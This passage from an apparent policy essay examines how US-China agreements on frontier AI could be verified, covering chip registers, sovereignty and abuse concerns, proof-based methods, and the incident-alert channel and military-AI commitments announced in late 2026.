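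A register can also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because chips in known places are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons. But each had submarines at sea that the other could not easily destroy, so revealing its silos did not leave it defenseless. Countries have no such backup for their largest data centers. After the bombing of Iran's declared enrichment plants, governments will take this risk seriously. Inspectors could keep exact locations confidential, but satellites would reveal most large sites anyway, so the added danger comes mainly from listing the smaller ones.

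### Sovereignty and abuse

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before technology does. Under the Scher draft, a French company would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector for a medium-sized training run in France. France would have no vote on the council unless the two founders, the United States and China, admitted it. Unlike the founders, countries outside the council could not veto inspections of their territory. The IAEA's system is also unequal, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but its Board has members from every region.

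Taiwan poses a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China has tolerated that arrangement for decades, but it might be less willing to accept one that covered Taiwan's most valuable industry.

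The powers that expose a secret project could also help a government control its own people. The Scher draft would concentrate AI chips in monitored buildings, track certain researchers' jobs and punish work on forbidden topics. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse these powers, but reply that an uncontrolled race is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. The proposed safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and transparency, also depend on governments already having courts and a press that can enforce them.

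Other researchers share the concern. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could misuse verification methods, and that publishing research on them may help evaders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for guardrails against abuse and concentrated power. A register of chips is much less dangerous in this respect than a register of researchers, which is a reason to rely on chips as much as possible.

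### What both countries might accept

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. They would first turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

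Focusing on checkable claims is a useful way around the argument over national accounts. No inspector can fully confirm a government's claim that it has declared all its chips, because the claim covers everything in the country. Inspectors could use monitoring equipment to test a much narrower claim, such as "This data center did not train a model above the limit in October." Two wary governments could start with narrow claims and build trust in the methods. But a government could truthfully make such a claim about every site it had declared while keeping another site secret.

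Shih and colleagues also want the two countries to develop verification methods through research that both can trust. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more testing and talks with authorities and industry. The paper is good evidence that scholars from both countries can agree on an agenda, but much weaker evidence of what either government would sign.

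Proof-based methods have some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that nobody should take AI developers' records on trust, and suggests cryptographic methods that can prove a fact about an AI system without exposing its weights or data. Such proofs would partly answer the secrecy objection, though they can cover only computers connected to the verification system.

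A design based on national regulators would be hard to apply in China. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. It predicts a layered arrangement with the United States instead of a single treaty. An international agency could not certify a Chinese regulator until one existed, so a first agreement might have to rely on scientists and companies.

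Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends a more modest approach he calls AI safety in parallel. Each country would manage the risks of its own AI and share selected warnings and testing methods, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control. Neither would need to verify much, because each would be acting in its own interest whatever the other did. This approach cannot support a mutual limit on training, because each side would want to know that the other was obeying it.

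### Official talks in late 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments are closer to Sheehan's approach than to any of the verification designs. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. On 20 September the U.S. treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The U.S. trade representative said the talks excluded export controls on chips. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

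Later that week the presidents agreed to set up the channel (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to a dialogue about what they now call "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

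Bessent set out the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

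Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither government has announced a way to verify compliance, which would be exceptionally hard because an inspector would need to know how officers reach decisions inside a rival's command centers.

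None of the commitments announced by late November included inspections, a chip register or any other means of verification. IFP had recommended in August that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It cited a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Excluding export controls makes a chip register harder to discuss, because China would have little reason to reveal where its chips are while the United States is trying to stop it from buying more.

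The alert channel is a small national account, since each government decides which of its own incidents to report. If China sends no alerts for a year, American officials will not know whether there were no incidents or China did not report them. Chinese officials will face the same problem if the United States sends none. In Scher and colleagues' hypothetical six-stage sequence, the second stage includes secure channels of this kind and annual confidential disclosures of data center locations and capacities. Neither government has publicly offered such disclosures.
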